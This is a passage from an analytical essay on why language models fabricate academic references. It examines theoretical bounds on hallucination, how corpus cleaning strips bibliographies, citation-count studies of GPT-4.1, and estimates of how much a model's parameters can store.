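Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 mentions of 5,000 works on a rare disease, and 4,000 of the works appear only once. The monofact rate for the subject is then 40%. With so few mentions, 7/√n rises to 0.07, so the minimum is about 33%. A model well calibrated on this subject would have to invent about a third of its references, even though the monofact rate for the whole corpus is 5%. So the theorem may predict many invented references in small fields after all. This could partly explain why GPT-4o fabricated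 more references on body dysmorphic disorder than on major depression, although nobody has measured the monofact rate for either. However, the minimum for a subject is lower if the model is badly miscalibrated on it, which can happen even when the model is calibrated on average.

The main theorem also covers only unprompted text. Kalai and Vempala discuss prompts in an appendix and find that they can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If the prompt already contains the facts, the model doesn't need to invent any. Naser's lists of candidate papers come close to this. Other prompts have no true continuation, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A request for 30 papers on a subject that has only 12 is similar, and we couldn't tell from the model's unprompted hallucination rate how it would respond.

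The theorem also leaves open what counts as one fact. A paper's title may appear on 20 web pages, only one of which gives the page numbers. If each detail counts as a separate fact, the page numbers are a monofact but the title is not. The theory then predicts partly wrong references much better than hallucinated ones. This would fit GPT-4.1's "Mega" reference, which had the right title but invented page numbers. However, the model could also have gotten the page numbers wrong because a number is harder to guess from context than a word.

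### From writing references to judging them

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, placed the theorem in a wider framework. Their paper, OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connects writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. The paper proves that:

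error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V| / |E| − δ

V is the set of valid texts, and δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, computed only from texts above the threshold. If a well-calibrated model gets 10% of the test wrong, and erroneous texts greatly outnumber valid ones, then at least about 20% of what it writes is wrong.

Suppose the model fails to recognise valid texts that make up 20% of the source. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. The few valid texts there can each receive only a tiny amount, so nearly all of the 20% goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts are only half of the test, and 20% of that half is 10% of the whole.

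The earlier bound then follows as a special case. For an arbitrary fact that never appeared in training, a model can judge no better than chance. The new version also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". It counts singletons instead of monofacts. Singletons are prompts that appear exactly once in training with a real answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

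This version assumes that each prompt has one correct answer. That is true of a question such as which page an article starts on, but not of a request for papers on RFM analysis, which has many. The general inequality still applies to such requests, as long as plausible false references far outnumber real ones.

In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all recur in training text and which models rarely get wrong. They also reject the idea that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of abstention would resolve most hallucinations. Much of the paper is about how tests reward guessing, which concerns later stages of training.

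References fall somewhere between birthdays and capital cities in how often each fact recurs in training text. Chatbots got the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation wrong. That title should recur if academics advertise their work, but the paper does not report how often it appears in the models' training text.

The framework has a natural place for the capacity explanation, under the heading of poor models. Let opt be the lowest error rate in judging that any setting of a model's parameters could achieve. Then:

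error rate in writing ≥ 2 × opt − |V| / |E| − δ

The paper illustrates this with a trigram model. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". It uses only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

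The paper does not apply the inequality to references, but it holds for the model that can store only 2 million works. That model fails to recognise the works behind 20% of mentions and so misjudges 10% of the test, which gives a minimum error rate of 20% for its writing. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) makes a similar distinction between errors about things that were missing from training and faulty recall of facts that were there.

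A model can also be poor because training did not find the best parameters, even though they exist. This matters for the conjecture because the remedies differ. If the model is too small to store the 3 million less-known works, the developer needs a larger model or a corpus with fewer other facts to store. If the model could store them but five mentions were too few for it to learn them, repeating them more often would make more sense.

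## Do references recur in training text, and how much repetition is enough?

Kalai and Vempala expected references to recur in training text because academics and their institutions advertise what they publish. But a model is trained only on the text its developers keep, and developers who document their data cleaning usually delete the bibliographies of academic papers. A work with hundreds of citations can therefore have very few full references in a corpus. Other copies survive on web pages, but it is unclear how many there are, or how many it takes for a model to learn a reference.

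### What developers do with bibliographies

Meta deleted every bibliography from the arXiv papers it used to train its first LLaMA models, as Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report in *LLaMA* (2023). It also deleted everything before the first section, which normally includes the paper's own title, authors and abstract. If one of these papers cited "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", the model would have seen little more than its label in the LaTeX source, perhaps "fader2005rfm". *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open imitation of Meta's corpus that also drops the bibliographies.

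Another widely used collection, peS2o, comes from the database behind Semantic Scholar. Soldaini and Lo removed references, figures and tables from the full texts (*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, 2023). Version 2 has about 8 million full texts and 31 million documents that contain only a title and an abstract. Training on it exposes a model to many real titles, but it has no field for authors, journal or pages, so anyone who wants the authors has to look them up by the paper's identification number. The corpus in *Dolma* (2024) includes peS2o unchanged, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) starts from a later version.

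Developers still remove reference lists from training text. *K2-V2* (2025) removes them from arXiv papers, and *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) removes references from biomedical papers by matching patterns in the text. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to clean a corpus of books and papers totalling 900 billion tokens. They instructed it to delete reference lists in any format, giving as an example an entry by "Smith, J. (2020)" with journal, volume and pages, but to keep citations in the running text, such as "(Smith, 2020)". A model trained on the cleaned text therefore sees many claims with a name and year attached, but not the reference entries that identify the cited works.

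Developers' stated reasons for removing references concern the quality of the prose. According to *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), training on author lists and bibliographies could make a medical model worse at writing like a person. Its developers replaced each in-text citation with a short summary of the cited paper. Marin's *Dataset Card*, which documents an open project's corpora, lists bibliographies, footnotes and citation links among the things that "don't add value to the main content". *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) removes citation markers as well as reference lists, so that the text refers less often to material the model won't be given.

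Wikipedia would be another good source of references, but its cleaned versions often lack them. The version described on TensorFlow's *wikipedia* page has no reference sections, and *FineWiki*, which covers 325 languages as of August 2025, leaves out most of these sections. But Wikimedia Enterprise added parsed references to its dataset of English and French articles in May 2026, so developers can now get them easily.

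The largest exception may be *Olmo 3*. It replaced peS2o with text from academic PDFs, which supply 805 billion of its 5.9 trillion training tokens. Its account of how it processed the PDFs includes filters for language, spam, duplicates, personal information, tables and numbers, and a step that removes web addresses. It doesn't mention removing reference lists, so they may well have survived. If half of the 84 million documents had 30 references each, the corpus would contain roughly 1.3 billion references. Semantic Scholar had titles and abstracts for 91 million papers in early 2023, so that would be about 14 references per paper. The average hides a very uneven distribution, but in a corpus like this Kalai and Vempala's premise would be reasonable. (The arXiv papers in Olmo 3's corpus come from *RedPajama* and so lack bibliographies.)

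### What happens to references on web pages and in PDFs

References also appear on journals' websites, CVs and reading lists. Several routine cleaning steps remove or damage them there.

Deduplication is the most direct threat to repetition. Touvron and colleagues removed duplicate lines from their web text, and *Dolma* removes exact duplicate paragraphs, which made up 18.7% of the paragraphs left after removing repeated web addresses. These filters are meant to remove boilerplate such as author bylines, but publication lists usually give each reference its own line or paragraph. If 20 pages contained the 2005 RFM reference in exactly the same style, such a filter could leave only one copy, but references in different styles would survive. The filter in *Olmo 3* targets repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. Most single references are shorter than that, so it mainly affects whole lists copied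 from page to page.

Filters meant to pick out good prose can also remove references. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how formatting disappears from training corpora, points out that C4, an influential collection of web text, kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Many academic profile pages put the title, authors and journal on separate lines without a full stop, so C4's rule would delete all three.

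PDFs are difficult because they store single characters and their positions on the page, without a reading order, as Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues explain in *olmOCR* (2025). If software misreads a page with two columns, it could attach the title of one reference to the journal of another. Poznanski's team also found that models given only an image of the page tended to complete unfinished sentences and invent text where the image was ambiguous. The team reduced this by also giving the models text extracted from the file. A model might complete a reference cut off at the bottom of a page in the same way, so a corpus could contain false references that no author wrote.

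Paywalls keep the full text of some papers out of training data. The crawler that collected PDFs for *Olmo 3*, for example, did not bypass them. Before filtering, Soldaini and Lo had 91.1 million titles and abstracts but only 11.3 million full texts, though paywalls are not the only reason for the gap. Publishers usually still show a paywalled paper's title and authors, but its reference list may be inaccessible. In fields where most journals charge for access, models would then see fewer references to every work, including open-access ones. This may be one reason Naser found more invented references in structural engineering than in AI.

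In the previous section's table of 10 million invented works, the monofact rate was 5%. If cleaning removed nine out of ten mentions at random, about 6.3 million of those works would disappear, and the monofact rate for the remaining mentions would rise to about 16%. Real cleaning isn't random, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. But a low monofact rate in the world's literature doesn't guarantee a low rate in a corpus.

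### How to count references in a corpus

Outsiders can count references in an open corpus, but not in the training text of models such as GPT-4.1. Infini-gram, a search index for very large text collections, counts how often an exact string occurs. OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. *Dolma* names two other inspection tools, WIMBD and Data Portraits.

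A good count would take a random sample of works from a catalogue such as OpenAlex, including works with no citations, and search the corpus for each title. An exact search would miss titles that are broken across lines or missing their subtitles. It would also overcount mentions of a paper called "Generative adversarial networks", because that is also the name of a technique. Requiring the first author's surname nearby would remove most of these false matches.

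The program should then count how often each of the other details appears with the title. A blog post that names a paper and links to it, for example, teaches a model nothing about its page numbers. We need a separate count for each field to tell whether a model had the chance to learn a complete reference.

The monofact rate is a share of mentions, so estimating it requires a different approach. One would have to extract the references from the corpus and match them to a catalogue. Yin's team did this for academic papers, and its search index matched 95.1% of references before further cleaning. This would be harder with cleaned web text, which no longer marks where a reference begins and ends.

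The count should also include repeated passes over the same document. Touvron and colleagues' training run went through Wikipedia about 2.45 times, and *Olmo 3* uses its arXiv papers more than twice on average. A reference in one of these documents therefore occurs more than once during training.

### Citation counts and GPT-4.1's accuracy

Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for the number of times its reference appears in training text. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 answers in Google Scholar. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 were partly wrong, and 17 were invented. GPT-4.1 did best on vision transformers and diffusion models, which have several very famous papers, and worst on graph transformers and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute.

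For works that existed, Niimi used a small language model to turn the generated record and the real one into vectors and measured how similar these were. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

According to this equation, doubling a paper's citations adds about 0.06, whether the count rises from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. If citations track exposures, accurate recall of obscure papers would therefore require many times more repetition.

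Niimi also reports two thresholds. The lower one, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores. Before fitting the curve, Niimi rescaled the scores so that the worst record in the sample became 0 and the best became 1. The midpoint therefore depends on which records were in the sample and does not mark a visible change in GPT-4.1 from guessing to remembering.

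Niimi says records above the upper threshold of 1,248 citations are "encoded nearly verbatim", but that threshold is just the lowest citation count among the records that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. The model made errors on many papers with more citations. For example, it left out the first author of "Switch Transformers" (3,143 citations) and put a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (12,218) in the wrong publication. At 1,248 citations, the equation above predicts a similarity of only 0.76, which is lower than the 0.80 scored by the "Mega" reference, most of whose details were made up.

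Niimi also compares records above and below the median of 818 citations. Each record scored 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented. The average was 1.245 for the more-cited group and 0.725 for the less-cited group. The statistics in the study's first version, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, show that these groups included all 100 records. But an invented paper has no citation count, and Niimi doesn't explain how the 17 invented ones were assigned to groups.

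If they counted as having zero citations, all 17 went into the low group, and this would account for most of the difference. The averages fit groups of 49 and 51 records. Under this assumption, the scores work out as follows:

| Group | Correct | Partly wrong | Invented | Average | Average without invented works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High citations (49) | 12 | 37 | 0 | 1.245 | 1.245 |
| Low citations (51) | 3 | 31 | 17 | 0.725 | 1.09 |

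The gap between the groups would shrink from 0.52 to about 0.16 among real papers. Even in the high group, only about a quarter of the records would be completely correct. The similarity analysis also has a smaller discrepancy, since it covers 81 records although 83 scored above zero.

The study has other limits, some of which Niimi acknowledges. It covers one model and one field, and GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, naming ones it had some memory of. Half of the records in the comparison had more than 818 citations, far more than a typical paper receives. The study therefore provides little evidence about papers with five or ten citations, which GPT-4.1 may rarely mention. The citation counts also date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff.

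The biggest problem is that we can't convert a work's 1,250 citations into a number of exposures without searching the training text. If OpenAI removed bibliographies from academic papers, most of those citations would have left no full reference in the corpus. But popular computer science papers also appear in blog posts, code repositories and course notes, though deduplication may have removed some of those copies.

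*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* used a fairer sample of 931 papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, including a group with a median of between 0 and 7 citations, depending on the field. It gave three models each paper's title and first author and asked them to fill in the rest of the reference. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which the researchers attribute to heavy reliance on memory. However, all three models could search the web, and popular papers are easier to find online. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Both sets appeared after its knowledge cutoff, so memory can't explain that drop. Repeating the test without search would give much better evidence of how recall depends on citation counts.

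### Which details a model learns first

A model may have learned one part of a reference well but have to guess the rest. Niimi checked seven details separately in the 68 partly wrong records and compared the accuracy of each detail with the logarithm of the citation count.

| Detail | Correlation with citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from low counts |
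| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Year | 0.04 | No relation |

Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many places, but rarely give full author lists or page numbers outside a bibliography. This makes sense, and it means that deleting bibliographies would harm a model's recall of full author lists and page numbers more than its recall of titles and first authors. Training on a corpus like peS2o, which has many titles and no author field, would widen this gap.

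Part of the order comes from the method, though. Niimi judged whether a paper existed mainly by its title, so a record with a badly wrong title usually counted as invented and was left out of this analysis. The remaining records were therefore bound to score well on titles.

The result for years may also have more to do with the prompt than with memory. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 doesn't recall the year of a particular paper, but picks one that suits the topic. But the prompt asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as the sample year in its template. In all four errors that Niimi prints as typical, GPT-4.1 gave 2023, while the correct years ranged from 2020 to 2022. The analysis also leaves out the 15 completely correct records. These had the right year, and some were among the most cited papers, so including them would probably have produced a stronger relation.

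A wrong year can then cause a wrong volume. After giving the year as 2023, GPT-4.1 placed "Switch Transformers" in volume 36 of a conference series. That volume is correct for 2023, since volume 33 came out in 2020 and volume 34 in 2021. A model can often work out the volume from the journal and year by a rule, but no such rule exists for page numbers.

### When similar references merge

Repetition doesn't always prevent errors. GPT-4.1 garbled the title of a 2020 article by Goodfellow and colleagues that has 19,612 citations, the most of any paper among Niimi's examples of typical errors. The model gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" instead of "Generative adversarial networks". The same group had published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014.

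GPT-4.1 seems to have combined the title of the 2014 paper with the journal of the 2020 article. Niimi traces the rest of the false title to the style of survey papers on the subject, but it is also the exact subtitle of a well-known 2013 paper, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, is also on Goodfellow's author list. So every part of the false title may come from a famous work.

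This can happen because the model writes one token at a time. After "Generative Adversarial", both "Nets" and "Networks" are likely, since the model has seen each many times after those authors' names. Once it has written one of them, the next words only need to fit the text so far, and continuations from several famous papers would fit. Repeating both references more often would strengthen both continuations without helping the model distinguish them.

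Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that can settle on a blend of two stored patterns if they are very similar. Niimi calls the comparison a conceptual analogy, and nobody examined GPT-4.1's internals to test it.

Models also sometimes replace one real reference with another. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* found that errors in the author, title and venue tended to occur together, as if the model had switched to a different paper. The models got 83.6% of individual details right. If errors had been spread randomly over nine details, only about a fifth of the entries would have been completely correct, but 50.9% were, which is consistent with errors occurring together. Some of these substitutions may have come from the search results rather than from memory.

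Merging matters for pretraining because a model can see a reference thousands of times, have room to store it, and still confuse it with a similar one. Niimi gives only one clear example, so we don't know how common merging is. The RFM article looks like another case, but the works it resembles are much less famous, so a weak memory of each would explain it just as well.

### From correlation to cause

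Even a perfect correlation between citation counts and accuracy wouldn't prove that repetition is responsible, because famous papers differ from obscure ones in other ways. People describe famous papers in many different words, and the papers often have short, memorable titles. They also appear in the kinds of text that developers rate highly and repeat during training.

Researchers have studied other kinds of facts more directly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. According to Niimi's summary, models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. Kandpal's team also trained a model after removing the relevant documents for some of the questions. It did worse on those questions, which is good evidence that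 the documents caused the higher accuracy. Niimi also cites a finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that a model's chance of reproducing a passage word for word rises with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.

Both findings make it likely that repetition helps with references too, but neither shows how many repetitions a reference needs. A quiz answer is usually a single name, and many documents that mention it also explain it. A reference needs a title, several authors, a journal and a string of numbers, all of them correct, and most documents that contain it don't explain the numbers. Miao and Kearns did vary repetition deliberately, but their models had fewer distinct facts to learn when the facts recurred more often.

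A better test would add made-up references to a training corpus, so that the model couldn't have learned them anywhere else. Some would appear once, others 5, 20, 100 or 500 times, in various citation styles. Researchers would keep the corpus size and the number of different references the same in every run, then ask the base model for each reference. They could also include pairs with similar titles and authors to see whether repetition makes the model merge them less or more often.

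This test, together with a count of real references, would help show whether a model fails because of too little repetition or too little capacity. If models need 100 exposures to learn a reference, and the full 2005 RFM reference appears only twice in a corpus, the model fails because it has seen the reference too rarely. A larger model might need fewer exposures, but the simpler explanation is that developers deleted most of the copies. If the reference appears 300 times and the model still can't reproduce it, Kalai and Vempala's suspicion about capacity becomes much more plausible.

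## Is there too little room in a model for every citable work?

Measurements on small models suggest that 25 billion parameters would be enough to store a reference for each of 250 million works, and the largest models have many times as many parameters. But references have to share those parameters with everything else in the corpus, and obscure ones are less likely to be stored. Kalai and Vempala's suspicion about capacity is therefore easy to accept for small models but harder to judge for large ones, which may also have stored references that they fail to recall.

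### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers measure knowledge capacity in bits. One bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits are enough for 1,024, which is roughly what it takes to store the number of an article's first page in a 1,000-page volume.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training models on invented facts. They used models similar to GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't work out one from another. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li then used the probability the trained model gave to the correct details, ignoring the filler words around them,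 to calculate the least information it must have stored to predict them so accurately.

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1. Model depth and width made little difference. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stored nearly as much as ordinary models of the same total size. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

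Other experiments give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since memorising a label is different from memorising a whole sequence or a fact inside an English sentence. All these models were far smaller than the largest current ones, so applying the figures to the largest models is an extrapolation.

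### How much the literature needs

The number of bits in a reference depends on how much of it a model could predict. Very roughly, a ten-word title might take 100 bits, since each word narrows down the next. Picking one author from about a million researchers takes 20 bits, so three authors add 60. The journal might take 10 bits, the year 5, and the first and last pages 15. The volume usually follows from the journal and year. The total is 190 bits, or about 200. A title and first author alone would take a little over 100, and a reference with ten authors would take over 300.

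The number of works is less clear. OpenAlex (2026) reported 477 million works in its catalogue early in the year, after adding 192 million from repositories and from DataCite, which registers research data. Many of the additions are datasets, software and other research objects that few people cite. *Walden*, which shares its name with the rebuilt system, compared the catalogue before and after the expansion. It found that journal records made up about 61% of the old version and 35% of the new one for publication years 2018 to 2024. If 35% held for all years, OpenAlex would have about 167 million journal records.

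| Works | Bits per work | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million (journal records) | 100 | 3.6 | 4.6 billion |
| 250 million | 200 | 2 | 25 billion |
| 250 million | 200 | 1 | 50 billion |
| 477 million (whole catalogue) | 300 | 0.8 | 179 billion |

A model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is less than a third of the 50 billion bits that the second row gives for the whole literature, so it couldn't store them all even if it stored nothing else. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, with about 375 billion parameters, could store them in only 7% of its parameters.

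OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts each model gets right, compared with open models of known size. Li's estimates are about 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which Niimi tested, and about 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. The true figures could easily be three times higher or lower. The method is also a little circular here, because it infers a model's room for facts from the facts it has stored. But even the low end of the range for GPT-4.1, 677 billion, is nearly four times the largest requirement in the table.

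### Why the room may not go to references

Bibliographies are a small part of what a model could memorise. At 2 bits per parameter, *K2-Horizon*'s 375 billion parameters hold 750 billion bits. If each of the 15.1 trillion tokens in its pretraining corpus contained just one bit that the model couldn't predict from general patterns, the model would have to leave out 95% of that detail.

What a model keeps depends on how much each item reduces the training loss. A 200-bit reference that occurs five times can save at most 1,000 bits over all of training. A grammatical pattern might take up as much room but save a hundredth of a bit on each of a billion sentences, which would total 10 million bits. Training therefore favours the pattern, and it favours a famous paper over an obscure one for the same reason.

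In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. If the capacity for references also fell twentyfold, a model would store only 0.05 bits of them per parameter, and would need a trillion parameters, instead of 50 billion, to store references to 250 million works. Most references probably appear fewer than 100 times, and the loss for those could be even greater.

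So a model's capacity for a kind of fact depends on how often those facts occur in its training data and what surrounds them. Too little room and too little repetition are therefore partly the same problem.

Bojie Li's measurements suggest that size still matters for obscure facts, even in very large models. The test has 1,311 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although they reason much better for their size. We would expect this if facts take up a certain amount of room however good the training method is.

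Some of the questions test something close to bibliographic knowledge. The model is given a computer scientist's name and has to provide the person's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

The way Li chose the questions exaggerates the effect of size, though. Li used six models of increasing size to set the difficulty levels, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The scores also depend on more than storage. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same parameters, scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned step by step before answering.

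### Why a full memory produces inventions

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that, at least under idealised conditions, a model with too little room for every work uses its memory more efficiently by giving a high score to every real work and some false ones than by forgetting some works and citing the rest correctly.

They treat the model as running a membership test. A small random subset of a huge set of plausible statements is factual, and they call these facts keys. During training, the model stores some information about the keys. It then takes a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be a fact.

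Programmers have used something similar since 1970. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a list, which never misses an item on the list but sometimes accepts one that isn't on it. It saves space by not storing the items themselves. We can picture such a filter as a series of yes-or-no checks, designed so that every real reference passes them all. Each check costs one bit of memory per reference. A false reference has an even chance of passing each check, so with b checks:

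share of false references that pass = 2⁻ᵇ

Guo and Li prove that a model with b bits per fact does no better than this when its errors are measured by logarithmic loss, the usual measure in training. A fact with score x adds −ln x to the loss, and a falsehood with score x adds −ln(1 − x). The loss for a fact grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the best model gives every real work a score above 0. Intermediate scores for doubtful references don't help. Lowering a falsehood's score from 0.4 to 0 reduces the loss, and it takes no extra memory if no fact has a score of 0.4. In the best solution, every fact therefore gets the same score, and every falsehood gets either that score or 0.

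With 10 bits per work, about one falsehood in 1,000 passes. If there are a million plausible false references for each real one, nearly 1,000 of them score just as high as the real work. It takes about 20 bits to bring the number down to one. (A work that takes 200 bits to specify has far more than a million possible alternatives, but a model that knows the subject and most of the details might be left with only 20 bits of doubt.)

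A developer can't remove these false references afterwards by raising the cut-off score, because any cut-off that rejects them also rejects all the real ones.

Forgetting does become worthwhile if the aim changes. Guo and Li also consider a model that simply accepts or rejects each statement. If it accepts a share r of the facts and a share f of the falsehoods, the number of bits it needs per fact is at least:

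r × log₂(r / f) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r) / (1 − f))

If the model accepts every real work, r = 1 and the result is the same as before. If it accepts only half of them, 10 bits per work are enough to lower f to about one in 4 million. With a million falsehoods per real work, the model would then accept only about 0.24 of them, or roughly one false reference for every two real ones it accepts, instead of nearly 1,000 for every one.

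Someone who wants citations would be better served by a model that forgot half the literature than by one that invented references. Limited room alone doesn't make a model invent many references, because the training objective also affects whether it forgets works or confuses them with false ones. But eliminating false references entirely would require memory that grows without limit as the number of plausible falsehoods grows.

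### Tests with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained tiny transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step included all these "real" strings and an equal number of new false ones, labelled as false. Most false strings scored low, but a visible group scored as high as the real ones. The models used about 12% more bits of memory than the theoretical minimum for their accuracy. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising real strings, the models also accepted many more false ones.

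They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. For comparison, they did the same with 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. The false ISBNs began with real prefixes and had valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. In 12 runs, the memory used was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The model did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers, although its pretraining data might have included many ISBNs.

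In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN. Even if it had used those bits perfectly, about 9% of false ISBNs would have scored like real ones. But the fine-tuning method changed only about one parameter for every 10,000 in the model, so this result is only weak evidence of how many ISBNs a model could learn in full pretraining.

These experiments support the theory for arbitrary strings. References differ from them in several ways:

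- References are only partly random. A model can reject a marketing paper by a particle physicist without having memorised either person's publications, so the theory applies only to the doubt that remains.
- The theory assumes a closed world, in which everything outside the training data is false. In reality, some references that a model has never seen are correct.
- The models scored statements that someone else supplied. A model that would accept 1,000 false references need not write any of them, though Kalai and colleagues' inequality does connect errors in judging with errors in writing.
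- Pretraining also uses a logarithmic loss, but a base model never sees false references marked as false.

Guo and Li expect a model to have very little room for some kinds of facts, including bibliographic entries. They support this with an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 made-up profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, got only about 40% of the details right, and a model with 7.2 million parameters made up nearly all of them.

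Size clearly helped, but the larger model doesn't seem to have run out of room. If the profiles contained about 50 bits each, like Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, all 400,000 would need 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could have held 25 times as much. Four exposures were probably too few for it to learn most of the profiles.

### When rules and facts compete

A real model also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and much else that lets it predict text it has never seen. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, published in October, divide the information that a model retains from its training text into rules, facts that the rules can't supply, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is C bits, the rules take R and the record takes M, then a model that recognises all n of its arbitrary facts must accept at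 least this share of falsehoods:

2^(−(C − R − M) / n)

A small change in R can make a large difference. Suppose that everything else in a 750-billion-bit memory leaves 5 billion bits for 250 million works, or 20 bits each. About one in a million false references then passes. If the rules take another 2.5 billion bits, a third of one per cent of the total, each work has only 10 bits, and about one in 1,000 false references passes. So a model with plenty of room overall could still become much worse at references because of a minor shift in what it learns.

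To test the competition, the researchers trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on artificial data resembling family trees. Some links were arbitrary, like "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol". Others followed from a rule, like "Alice's grandmother is Carol". When the researchers raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the numbers of arbitrary and rule-based training facts fixed, models of a given size generally accepted more false versions of the arbitrary facts. Larger models could learn both kinds of fact and accept no false versions. The best mixture of the two kinds depended on model size.

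The measure in this experiment is very strict. The researchers set the cut-off low enough to accept every true fact, so a single badly learned fact could make it accept many falsehoods too. They describe the evidence as qualitative, and they didn't measure how many bits the model used for rules and how many for facts. The experiment makes it more plausible that other learning crowds out references, but it doesn't show whether this happens in a model a hundred thousand times larger.

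### Stored references that don't come to mind

GPT-4.1 may have stored the 2005 paper on iso-value curves and still failed to produce it when Niimi asked for papers on RFM analysis. In that case, more room in the model wouldn't help, because the problem would be recalling the reference from the topic.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate these two kinds of failure for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model can either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the passage, two about the item that comes later in the passage and two about the earlier one. The model has to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

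The best of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning, and still missed 11–12% with it. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. So reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has already stored.

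The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and recalled 63.3% of those. For the most-viewed fifth, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those. Models may therefore store more of the obscure facts they get wrong than the earlier research on rare facts suggested.

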